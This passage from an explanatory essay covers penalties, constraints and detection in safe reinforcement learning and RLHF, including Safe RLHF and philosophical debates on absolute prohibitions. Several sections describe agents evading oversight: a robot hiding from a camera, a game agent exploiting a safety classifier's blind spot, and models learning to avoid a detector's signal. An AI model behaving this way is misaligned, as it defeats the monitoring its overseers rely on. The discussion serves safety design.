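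The experiments used small grid worlds. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. When the robot had a separate indicator for lava, the method reliably kept it out. In a harder version, the robot saw 50 numbers for each square and had no lava indicator. The method still worked nearly as well if the reward depended directly on those numbers. It did worse if the reward depended on a classifier that sorted each square into dirt, grass or target. In that case, the robot had to infer the true reward from behaviour planned on terrain the classifier had sorted. A robot that took the reward literally also did worse with the classifier, because the classifier was fairly likely to mistake at least one lava square for the target.

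The same method helped when two sensors disagreed. In training, both sensors identified the terrain correctly. In the test, one sensor identified lava as the target and the other identified it as grass. The written function relied on one sensor, but a function that relied on the other would have worked just as well in training. The cautious robot therefore went to a target that both sensors identified correctly.

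A robot that is cautious about unfamiliar things can miss rewards. If the lava squares in the example were really gold worth 20 each, the robot would give up 44 points by taking the detour. If no detour existed, it would stay where it was, because standing still is worth 0 and crossing could score as low as −34. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot avoids good surprises as well as bad ones, and suggest that it should use its uncertainty to ask the designer questions.

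The method also works only if the functions the robot considers include one close to the true function. The experiments used simple weighted sums and small maps that a planner could solve exactly, so they are better evidence that the idea works than of how a robot would behave in a real house.

### Harm that escapes detection

A designer can include a harm in the penalty and still fail to detect it when it happens. If a detector catches a fraction q of harms, the expected penalty for each harm is q × L. For the camera that caught one breakage in three, that is L/3.

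Economists use the same formula for crime. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, gives the example of a $1,000 fine with a 1 in 10 chance of conviction, which deters roughly as much as a certain loss of $100. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, assumes that people commit an offence if its expected utility is higher than that of their other options. With a gain Y, a fine f and a probability of conviction p, the expected utility is

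pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y)

For an agent that maximises expected reward, U is linear and the formula reduces to Y − pf. Doubling the fine then deters exactly as much as doubling the chance of conviction. Since police are expensive and a larger fine costs almost nothing, this seems to favour rare, severe punishments. A designer is similarly tempted to raise L, because that is much easier than building a better detector.

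People may not respond this way. Becker reports that people with judicial experience commonly believe changing the probability of punishment has more effect than changing its severity. The human value function discussed earlier would produce this pattern. Doubling the probability doubles the weight of the expected loss, but doubling the fine multiplies it by only 2^0.88, or about 1.84. (This ignores the extra weight people give to small probabilities.) An artificial agent that maximises expected reward weighs losses in proportion to their size, but it has to learn from experience, and rare, severe penalties are the hardest kind to learn from.

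Agents can also change q by their own behaviour. Suppose a forbidden shortcut gains the robot 5 per run and a camera catches it one time in three. By switching off its lights, which costs it 2, the robot cuts the chance of being caught to 1%. Its options are

use the shortcut openly: 5 − L/3

use it in the dark: 3 − 0.01L

stay out: 0

The robot uses the shortcut openly if L is below about 6 and stays out if L is above 300. Between those values, the penalty only makes it turn off its lights while using the shortcut. If darkness hid it completely, no value of L would keep it out. The designer would then have to make hiding reduce the robot's reward by more than 5, for instance with a camera that works in the dark.

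In the Road Runner experiments, a person watched the agent for the first hours of training, blocked any move that was about to kill it on level 1, and penalised it for trying. Saunders and colleagues then trained a classifier to take over from the person. Deaths were rare at first, but after 16 million frames they rose almost to the level of an agent with no supervision. The agent had found that it could move along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote. The classifier didn't classify this as dangerous, probably because the position looked so different from its training examples.

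A larger penalty would not have prevented these deaths, because the agent wasn't penalised for them at all. Saunders and colleagues instead spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the classifier's 20,000 training frames. This cut the death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 without supervision. The agent had found this way of dying by trying many things at random, not by setting out to deceive anyone, and training reinforced it because it brought points and no penalty. Similarly, penalising a model for a detector's signal can teach it to avoid the signal while continuing the behaviour.

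False alarms also weaken a penalty. Stigler points out that convicting innocent people encourages crime, because staying honest no longer protects anyone from punishment. If a detector flags 90% of harmful acts and 20% of harmless ones, choosing a harmless act over a harmful one reduces the agent's expected penalty by only 70% of L. The designer could compensate by raising L, but that would also increase the expected penalty for harmless acts and push the agent towards doing nothing.

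### When every harm has the same penalty

Stigler argues that even if severe punishments cost the state little, it shouldn't give every offender the maximum, because that would remove marginal deterrence, the extra punishment someone faces for committing a worse crime instead of a lesser one. If the penalty for a minor assault is death, an attacker faces no further penalty for committing murder. Similarly, a thief who will lose a hand for taking $5 may as well take $5,000. Becker instead explains the limit on punishment by saying that society also counts the offender's gain. Stigler doubts this, since he sees no evidence that society values what a murderer or an arsonist gets out of the crime.

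The Minmax penalty has this weakness, and so does a reward function that subtracts a fixed amount once per run for any damage. After breaking one vase, the robot can break the rest without further penalty.

Leahy, Mann and Serlin (2023), in *Safety-Aware Task Composition for Discrete and Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, use several levels of penalty to avoid this. An ordinary step has a small penalty, such as 0.1. The penalty is C times as large for passing through an undesirable region, and C times as large again for passing through a region that the agent should avoid above all. Ending the run in the wrong place has either that last penalty or one C times as large, depending on how bad the ending is.

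In a world without randomness, the multiplier C is the number of steps the agent may add to its route to avoid something worse. C must be at least as large as the longest route the agent could need, so that even if every step of that route incurred the milder penalty, the total would be no worse than a single penalty from the next level up.

Suppose a robot has to leave a room, and using any of the three exits causes some harm. With C = 20, the penalties are 0.1 for a step, 2 for a scratched floor, 40 for a broken vase and 800 for an injured dog. The table compares these penalties with a flat penalty of 800 for any harm.

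| Exit | Steps | Total with a flat penalty | Total with graded penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injures the dog | 3 | −800.3 | −800.3 |
| Breaks the vase | 6 | −800.6 | −40.6 |
| Scratches the floor | 9 | −800.9 | −2.9 |

Lowering the penalty for minor harms can protect against serious ones. Under the flat penalty, the robot injures the dog to save six steps. Under the graded penalties, it scratches the floor instead, although no penalty is higher than before and two are much lower.

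The ladder is less strict when outcomes are uncertain. A 5% risk of injuring the dog has an expected penalty of 40, the same as certainly breaking the vase, so the robot would accept a 4% risk to the dog to save the vase. Lowering the accepted risk to 0.1% requires C = 1,000, which puts the penalties at 100 for the floor, 100,000 for the vase and 100 million for the dog. Leahy and colleagues prove their results only for worlds without randomness. They say this condition can easily be relaxed in practice, but C then also determines how much risk of a serious harm the agent accepts to avoid a minor one.

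Large ranges also make learning harder. Leahy and colleagues found that the penalties slowed training, and they added the penalties only after the agent could reach its goals. They note that a smaller multiplier than the theory requires often works. They demonstrated the method in two grid worlds and a physics simulation, using the best policies from four training runs, so their results show what the method can do but not how often it fails.

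Some training software makes all penalties the same size. In the Space Invaders experiments, Saunders and colleagues used a common setting that turns every reward into +1 or −1. With that setting, the scratch, the vase and the dog would each get a reward of −1.

### A reversed sign

A learning algorithm can also use a carefully graded list of harms to identify the worst outputs. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes what happened when a programming error reversed the grading. The researchers were training a language model to continue stories in a positive, happy tone. People chose the best of four continuations, and a reward model learned to predict their choices. Their instructions were to treat sexually explicit or offensive text as strongly negative, even if its tone was positive. A KL penalty, the kind of anchor described earlier, kept the model close to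 natural language.

A change to the code flipped the sign of the reward. That alone would normally have produced gibberish, but the same error also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, so training kept the model's text fluent while pushing it toward the lowest-rated content. The model soon produced only sexually explicit text, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep during training and discovered the problem only after it had finished.

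The size of the penalty matters a lot in such an accident. The paper's formula for the best policy under a working KL penalty multiplies the original probability of each text by exp(reward/β). Suppose explicit text makes up 1 in 10,000 of the original model's outputs, all other text has a reward of 0, and β is 1.

| Reward for explicit text | Share of outputs, correct sign | Share of outputs, reversed sign |
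|---|---|---|
| −5 | About 1 in 1.5 million | 1.5% |
| −10 | About 1 in 220 million | 69% |

The heavier penalty makes an already rare output rarer if the penalty's sign is correct, but if the sign is reversed, that output goes from an occasional problem to most of what the model writes.

Designers still have reason to include harms in the objective. If the instructions had not mentioned explicit text, the reversed model might only have written gloomy stories, but correct training would have done less to discourage explicit ones. Anyone who read a few samples would also have noticed the error. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* suggests letting anyone who rates the outputs stop the training, much as Toyota's workers can stop the production line by pulling a cord. Before training starts, a designer can also use the final training code to score a few obviously good and obviously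 terrible outputs, and check that the terrible ones score lower.

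## Strict limits instead of larger weights

An agent that pays a price for harm will do any amount of it, provided each harm earns enough. A designer can instead set a limit on harm and have the agent earn as much as it can within that limit. The usual version, a constrained decision problem, keeps separate scores for reward and harm:

maximise expected reward, subject to expected harm ≤ d

The number d is the budget. The agents that collided so often in the Safety Gym tests were trained with such a budget, so setting one doesn't guarantee safe behaviour in training. But a budget can express some aims that a fixed penalty can't.

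### What a fixed penalty cannot do

Suppose a risky policy earns 10 and does 1 unit of harm, a safe policy earns 0 and does none, and the budget allows 0.3 units of harm on average. The agent may pick between them at random before each run. If it picks the risky policy with probability q, it earns 10q and does q units of harm on average. It earns the most within the budget at q = 0.3, for an average of 3.

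With a fixed penalty of L per unit of harm, the agent's score is q(10 − L).

| Penalty L | Best share of risky runs | Average harm |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10 | 100% | 1 |
| Exactly 10 | Any share scores the same | Anything from 0 to 1 |
| Above 10 | 0% | 0 |

Even at 10, the agent has no reason to settle on 30%. With a budget, the delivery robot's owner can also hold the average breakage risk at 1%, which no adjustment of the penalty could reliably do. The robot then takes the shortcut on about 47% of runs and the careful route on the rest, and earns 8.95 per run instead of 8.

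*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post by the computer scientist Csaba Szepesvári, explains why this happens in general. Any single reward function has at least one optimal policy that never randomises, but the best policy for a constrained problem may have to randomise. A designer therefore can't rely on adding the two scores with fixed weights to solve the problem, even if they know the ideal weights. Szepesvári calls the belief that this always works the scalarization fallacy.

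A budget also makes the best action in one situation depend on unrelated situations. In Szepesvári's example, an agent starts on the left or on the right. Moving from left to right earns a reward but subtracts 1 point from the constrained score, staying on the right adds 1 point, and the average score must not fall below zero. If the agent starts on the left in 75% of runs, it may move in a third of them. If it starts there in only 60% of runs, it may move in two thirds of them. Each move is as harmful as before, but the agent may move more often because it gains more points from the runs that start on the right. Under a fixed penalty, the best action on the left wouldn't depend on how often the agent starts there.

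Randomising can also be hard to defend. A passenger hurt on the risky route would probably not accept a random draw as the reason the car went that way. Szepesvári notes that random choices raise problems of accountability and explanation. But avoiding them is difficult too, because even checking whether any policy without randomness meets the limits is NP-hard.

These results bear on the reward hypothesis, Richard Sutton's proposal that all goals can be understood as maximising the expected sum of a single reward. Szepesvári concludes that the hypothesis is limiting for problems with constraints. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) shows that a broad class of problems, including constrained ones, can't be written as a fixed reward that depends only on state and action. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues) sets out to specify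 exactly the conditions goals must meet for the hypothesis to hold. This limitation matters to a designer only if they want a mix of policies. A designer who would reject the risky policy at any frequency loses nothing by using a large fixed penalty.

### A price that rises and falls

The standard way to solve a constrained problem is the Lagrangian method, which turns the limit back into a price but lets the price change. The agent maximises

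reward − μ × (harm − d)

where μ is the current price of harm. (Most papers call it λ, which we keep for the penalty ratio.) After each round of training, the designer's program measures the harm and updates the price:

new μ = max(0, μ + η × (harm − d))

The step size η sets how fast the penalty weight changes. The weight rises while harm exceeds the limit and falls otherwise, but never below zero.

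In the example with a budget of 0.3, let η be 1 and let the penalty weight start at zero. An agent that always uses the best policy for the current weight begins with the risky one. That policy exceeds the budget by 0.7, so the weight rises by 0.7 per round. After 15 rounds it reaches 10.5, and the agent switches to the safe policy. The weight then falls by 0.3 per round until it drops below 10, and the agent switches back. In the long run the rises and falls must balance, so the agent uses the risky policy in 30% of rounds.

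The average over rounds is therefore right, but the policy in any one round either does more than three times the permitted harm or earns no reward. A designer who stops training and keeps the latest policy gets one of these extremes. Szepesvári suggests updating the penalty weight much faster than the policy, so that the policy changes only a little before the weight responds. In a simulation with one state and two actions, this settled on the correct mix of actions, while updating the policy faster kept swinging between the extremes. He found that nearly all the papers on learning in constrained problems that used two speeds updated the policy faster. He had not seen a complete proof that his version works, and it converged slowly even in this simple case.

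### Safe RLHF

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, applied the Lagrangian method to language models. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare replies and a model learns to predict their preferences. Crowdworkers ranked each pair of replies twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and labelled a reply safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. They agreed with each other more often when judging helpfulness (69%) and safety (67%) separately than when giving one overall preference (62%).

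The researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the safety data. The cost is positive for a harmful reply and negative for a harmless one. Ideally, no reply would have a positive cost, but that is hard to guarantee for every possible reply, so Dai and colleagues limited the average cost instead. The price changes by the rule

ln(new μ) = ln μ + α × μ × (average cost − limit)

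With their later setting of α = 0.04, an average cost 2 points over the limit raises the multiplier μ from 1 to 1.08 or from 5 to 7.46, but raises a μ of 0.1 by less than 1%. μ therefore responds slowly to new harm after a long safe period has brought it close to zero. They also divide the combined objective by 1 + μ, so that a high μ shifts the weight from helpfulness to safety without making the training steps larger.

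The researchers started from Alpaca-7B, a small open model, and ran the process three times. Crowdworkers rated 53.08% of the original model's replies to the test prompts as harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. Human judges also found the final model much more helpful. These improvements can't all be attributed to the changing weight on harm. Each round also added new preference data, and from the second round on, the researchers attacked the model to find prompts that still produced harmful replies. They also tightened the limit on average cost from 0 to −3 after the first round.

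A comparison with seven fixed weights on the harm penalty, from 0.01 to 100, is a better test of letting the weight change during training. Models trained with weights of 0.5 or below neglected harmlessness, and those trained with weights of 5 or above neglected helpfulness. Weights of 1 and 2 worked better, but GPT-4 still judged the replies to be worse than those from the model trained with the changing weight.

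This is somewhat surprising, because the all-or-nothing problem largely disappears in language-model training. Like most such methods, Safe RLHF includes an anchor that keeps the model close to its starting point. If a model starts out equally likely to use the risky and the safe policy of our example, and the anchor has a strength of 1, the best share of risky runs at a fixed penalty L is

1 / (1 + e^(L − 10))

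A fixed penalty of 10.85 then gives exactly 30%. But with an anchor strength of 0.1, the share falls from 90% to 10% as the penalty L rises from 9.78 to 10.22, so the designer would have to guess it very accurately. In this setting, I think the changing penalty helps mainly by finding the right value during training. The seven fixed weights were widely spaced, with none between 2 and 5, so an untested one might have done as well.

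### Later methods

Later papers have kept the separate cost model. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) applies the same Lagrange multiplier update to models that also process images. Safe RLHF does not formally guarantee that a trained model meets its limit, so *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) requires the limit to hold with high confidence. For example, suppose the limit is −3 and 1,000 sampled replies have an average cost of −3.1 with a standard deviation of 5. The model seems to pass, but its true average cost could plausibly be as high as −2.84 (the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval), so a high-confidence rule would reject it.

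*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a method that applies the trade-off while the model generates text, without changing the model's parameters. It also describes SafeDPO, a 2025 method that handles the constrained problem with supervised learning, without reinforcement learning.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) goes back to a fixed penalty. Simple arithmetic shows that this need not fail if the penalty applies to the excess over the budget and not to every harm. In our example, the score would be

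10q − K × max(0, q − 0.3)

For any K above 10, the best choice is exactly q = 0.3, so setting K far too high doesn't make the agent more timid. But the penalty depends on the average harm of the whole policy, so a designer can't attach it to single acts as an ordinary reward.

### Disasters that fit the budget

A limit on average harm allows safe replies to offset dangerous ones. A model just meets Safe RLHF's limit of −3 if 90% of its replies have a cost of −5 and 10% have a cost of +15. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) defines a reply as safe only if its own cost is zero or less. If we count the negative costs in the example as zero, the average becomes +1.5 and the model fails.

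A limit on average harm doesn't help with rare disasters, which can add little to the average even when nothing offsets them. Suppose one delivery robot breaks a £3 cup on one run in ten, and another starts a fire that does £300 of damage on one run in 1,000. Both do 30p of damage per run on average, so any limit on the average that allows one also allows the other.

Conditional value at risk distinguishes them. It is the average harm in the worst cases, such as the worst 1% of runs. Of the second robot's worst 1% of runs, a tenth cause fires and the rest cause no damage, so the average harm is £30.

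| Runs counted | Robot that breaks cups | Robot that starts fires |
|---|---|---|
| All | £0.30 | £0.30 |
| Worst 10% | £3 | £3 |
| Worst 1% | £3 | £30 |
| Worst 0.1% | £3 | £300 |

A designer who limits the average of the worst 1% of runs to £5 allows the first robot and rejects the second. A limit on the worst 10% would still not distinguish between them, so the designer has to choose the share based on how large and how frequent the worst harms are. A rare enough disaster can still pass. The second robot would meet the £5 limit if it started a fire on fewer than one run in 6,000.

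A smaller share makes the limit harder to check, because the test runs may not include a single rare disaster. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* also describes RAD, a 2026 method that avoids choosing a share by constraining the whole distribution of costs. In the simplest version of this rule, a new policy must be no more likely than a reference policy to exceed any given level of harm. Neither robot passes this test against the other, because the one that starts fires is more likely to do over £3 of damage and the one that breaks cups is more likely to do some damage.

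### Infinite weight

A designer who wants no fires at all might make the penalty infinite. This works when some option is certain to avoid the harm. If every option carries some risk, all have an expected value of minus infinity, and the agent has no reason to prefer a risk of one in a billion to a risk of one in two. Ranking options by risk first and reward second fixes this, but then reward matters only when options have exactly equal risks. The bottle-carrying agent that stood still in its corridor had a milder version of this problem.

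Philosophers have debated this in discussing absolutist moral theories, which hold that some kinds of act are wrong whatever their consequences. Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, imagine a skier who is about to kill several people. Shooting the skier would save them, but we don't know whether the skier is endangering them intentionally. Jackson and Smith assume that absolutists forbid killing someone who endangers others unintentionally. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, extends the problem to any theory in which one consideration outweighs every possible amount of another. He considers what such a theory could imply about an act that has a probability p of being of the forbidden kind.

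If the theory forbids the act whenever p is above zero, it forbids almost everything. For instance, any act might break a promise the agent has forgotten making. If it forbids the act only when p is 100%, the prohibition hardly ever applies, because almost nothing is certain.

The remaining possibility is a threshold, which gives inconsistent results when acts are combined. Suppose an act is prohibited if it carries more than a 5% chance of a wrongful killing, and two skiers on different slopes each have a 4% chance of being someone it would be wrong to kill. Shooting either skier is permissible, whether or not the other is shot. But shooting both carries a 7.8% chance of at least one wrongful killing, so doing both is prohibited. Huemer thinks this violates the plausible principle that if two acts are each right regardless of whether the other is done, it is right to do both.

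### Can a threshold be saved?

One reply is that the absolute prohibition covers only intentional harm, and that people can usually be sure of their own intentions. Huemer answers that someone may intend to harm a particular person without being sure that the person is innocent, so the theory still has to specify how likely innocence must be before the act is forbidden.

A defender can also apply the threshold to a whole series of acts, so that the second shot becomes wrong once the first has been fired. Huemer tests this on criminal trials. Suppose the threshold is 5% and courts convict only if the chance of innocence is below a thousandth of that, or one in 20,000. If every conviction came close to this very cautious limit, the chance of having punished at least one innocent person would still pass 5% after about 1,000 convictions, and the courts would have to stop convicting people. If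 each juror counted only their own past verdicts, the standard of proof would depend on who was on the jury.

A third proposal limits the risk to each individual. With a limit of 10%, a society may run a court system that will certainly punish some innocent people, as long as no one person's risk of wrongful punishment exceeds 10%. Huemer objects with an example of a soldier in a just war who has three ways to end it, each of which saves far more lives than it takes.

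| Tactic | Highest risk to any innocent person | Expected innocent deaths | Under the 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoot the enemy leader's brother, who is probably a combatant | 10.1% | 0.1 | Forbidden |
| Bomb a building with 500 people, who are either all combatants or all innocent | 10% | 50 | Allowed |
| Destroy one of ten cities at random, each with a million innocent people | 10% | 1 million | Allowed |

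The rule rejects the least harmful tactic and allows the worst, because choosing the victims at random keeps each person's risk within the limit. If a fleet of delivery robots had only a per-person limit, it could likewise cause a large amount of harm and stay within the limit by spreading that harm over many people.

Huemer's own solution is to give up infinite weights. If a violation that is sure to happen has a finite weight W, a violation with probability p has a weight of p × W. This is the expected penalty the delivery robot has used from the start, so the robot again tolerates some risk. A very large W still protects people in all but extreme circumstances.

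Lee-Stronach's *Morality, Uncertainty* defends prohibitions by separating several kinds of theory that the debate had confused, and proves formal results about what is and isn't possible under risk. Another way to keep prohibitions is to treat risks below some threshold as zero. If that threshold were 0.2% per run, the delivery robot could take the careful route, but its risk would still add up over many runs, so the problem of combined acts returns.

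Applying the limit to a whole series seems to me more workable for a machine than for a jury. The designer can define the series, such as all of one robot's runs in a year, and choose at the start a policy that keeps the total risk within the budget. The robot then never has to treat a run as forbidden merely because of earlier bad luck. But someone must still decide which robots' runs count toward the same budget. If each of 10,000 robots has its own budget of a 1% chance of a fire per year, the owner can expect about 100 fires a year.

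### The paralysis argument

A finite weight can also forbid almost every action if harms done count for more than benefits conferred. MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) argue in *The paralysis argument* that common views about the ethics of harm lead to this result.

The argument starts from the long-term effects of ordinary acts. Driving to the supermarket slightly delays other drivers, and a delay of milliseconds can change which sperm fertilises an egg and therefore who is born. The people born as a result affect others in turn. Some will cause fatal accidents that wouldn't otherwise have happened, and others will take the place of people who would have caused different ones. The driver has no reason to expect the trip to cause more deaths than it prevents, but over time it may cause thousands and prevent thousands.

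To show why this matters, they imagine a box with two enchanted dice. Shaking the box earns you $1 and will either save a life or kill someone, depending on the roll. Most people who believe in constraints on doing harm would say you shouldn't shake it, because the chance of saving a life doesn't make up for the chance of killing someone. MacAskill and Mogensen think driving to the supermarket is much like shaking the box.

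In a standard case, you could save five people from drowning only by driving over someone on a narrow path, and most people think you shouldn't. This suggests that a death you cause weighs more than five deaths you allow, so suppose it has a weight of 6 and every other death or rescue has a weight of 1. If going out for groceries leads to 100 deaths and 100 rescues, it scores 100 − 600 = −500. If you stay at home and allow the same number of deaths and rescues, that scores 100 − 100 = 0. The groceries are worth too little to make up the difference. Giving deaths you cause a weight of 1.1 would also favour staying at home, by a margin that grows with the number of people affected.

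The argument would fail if lives you save yourself also counted six times as much as rescues you allow, because the two extra weights would cancel. MacAskill and Mogensen reject this weighting with another case. You have a vial of medicine that can save one person, but you could let someone else use it to save five people you can't reach. If your own rescues counted six times as much, you would have to keep the vial and save one person, which is clearly wrong.

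They discuss several objections and find none of them very convincing. A critic might hold that effects nobody can foresee don't matter morally, or that you don't do harm when the chain of events runs through other people's free choices. A related objection is that some step between the drive and a distant death is too insubstantial for the drive to count as doing harm. Others might object that, judged before you set off, the drive makes nobody's prospects worse on balance, or that many of the people harmed would never have existed if you had stayed at home. The last objection is that the argument relies on a mistaken idea of what it means to allow something.

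Their preferred response is to accept a very demanding duty to improve the long-term future. The argument assumes that an act's hidden harms and benefits balance, which need not be true of an act meant to improve the distant future. With the weights above, such an act would have to save more than 500 extra lives to score better than staying at home. The later published version, *The Paralysis Argument*, reaches the same conclusion. Someone who accepts it may go out, but has little freedom to spend the day on anything except improving the long-term future.

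The same reasoning applies to the harm-averse agents of Richens and colleagues if doing nothing is the default action. An agent that could predict far enough ahead would expect any errand to harm some people, and benefits to others would not remove the extra weight on those harms. In practice, discounting hides the problem by giving distant deaths almost no weight. But a designer who raises γ so that the agent gives more weight to delayed harms also increases the weight on harms that no choice of errand can avoid.
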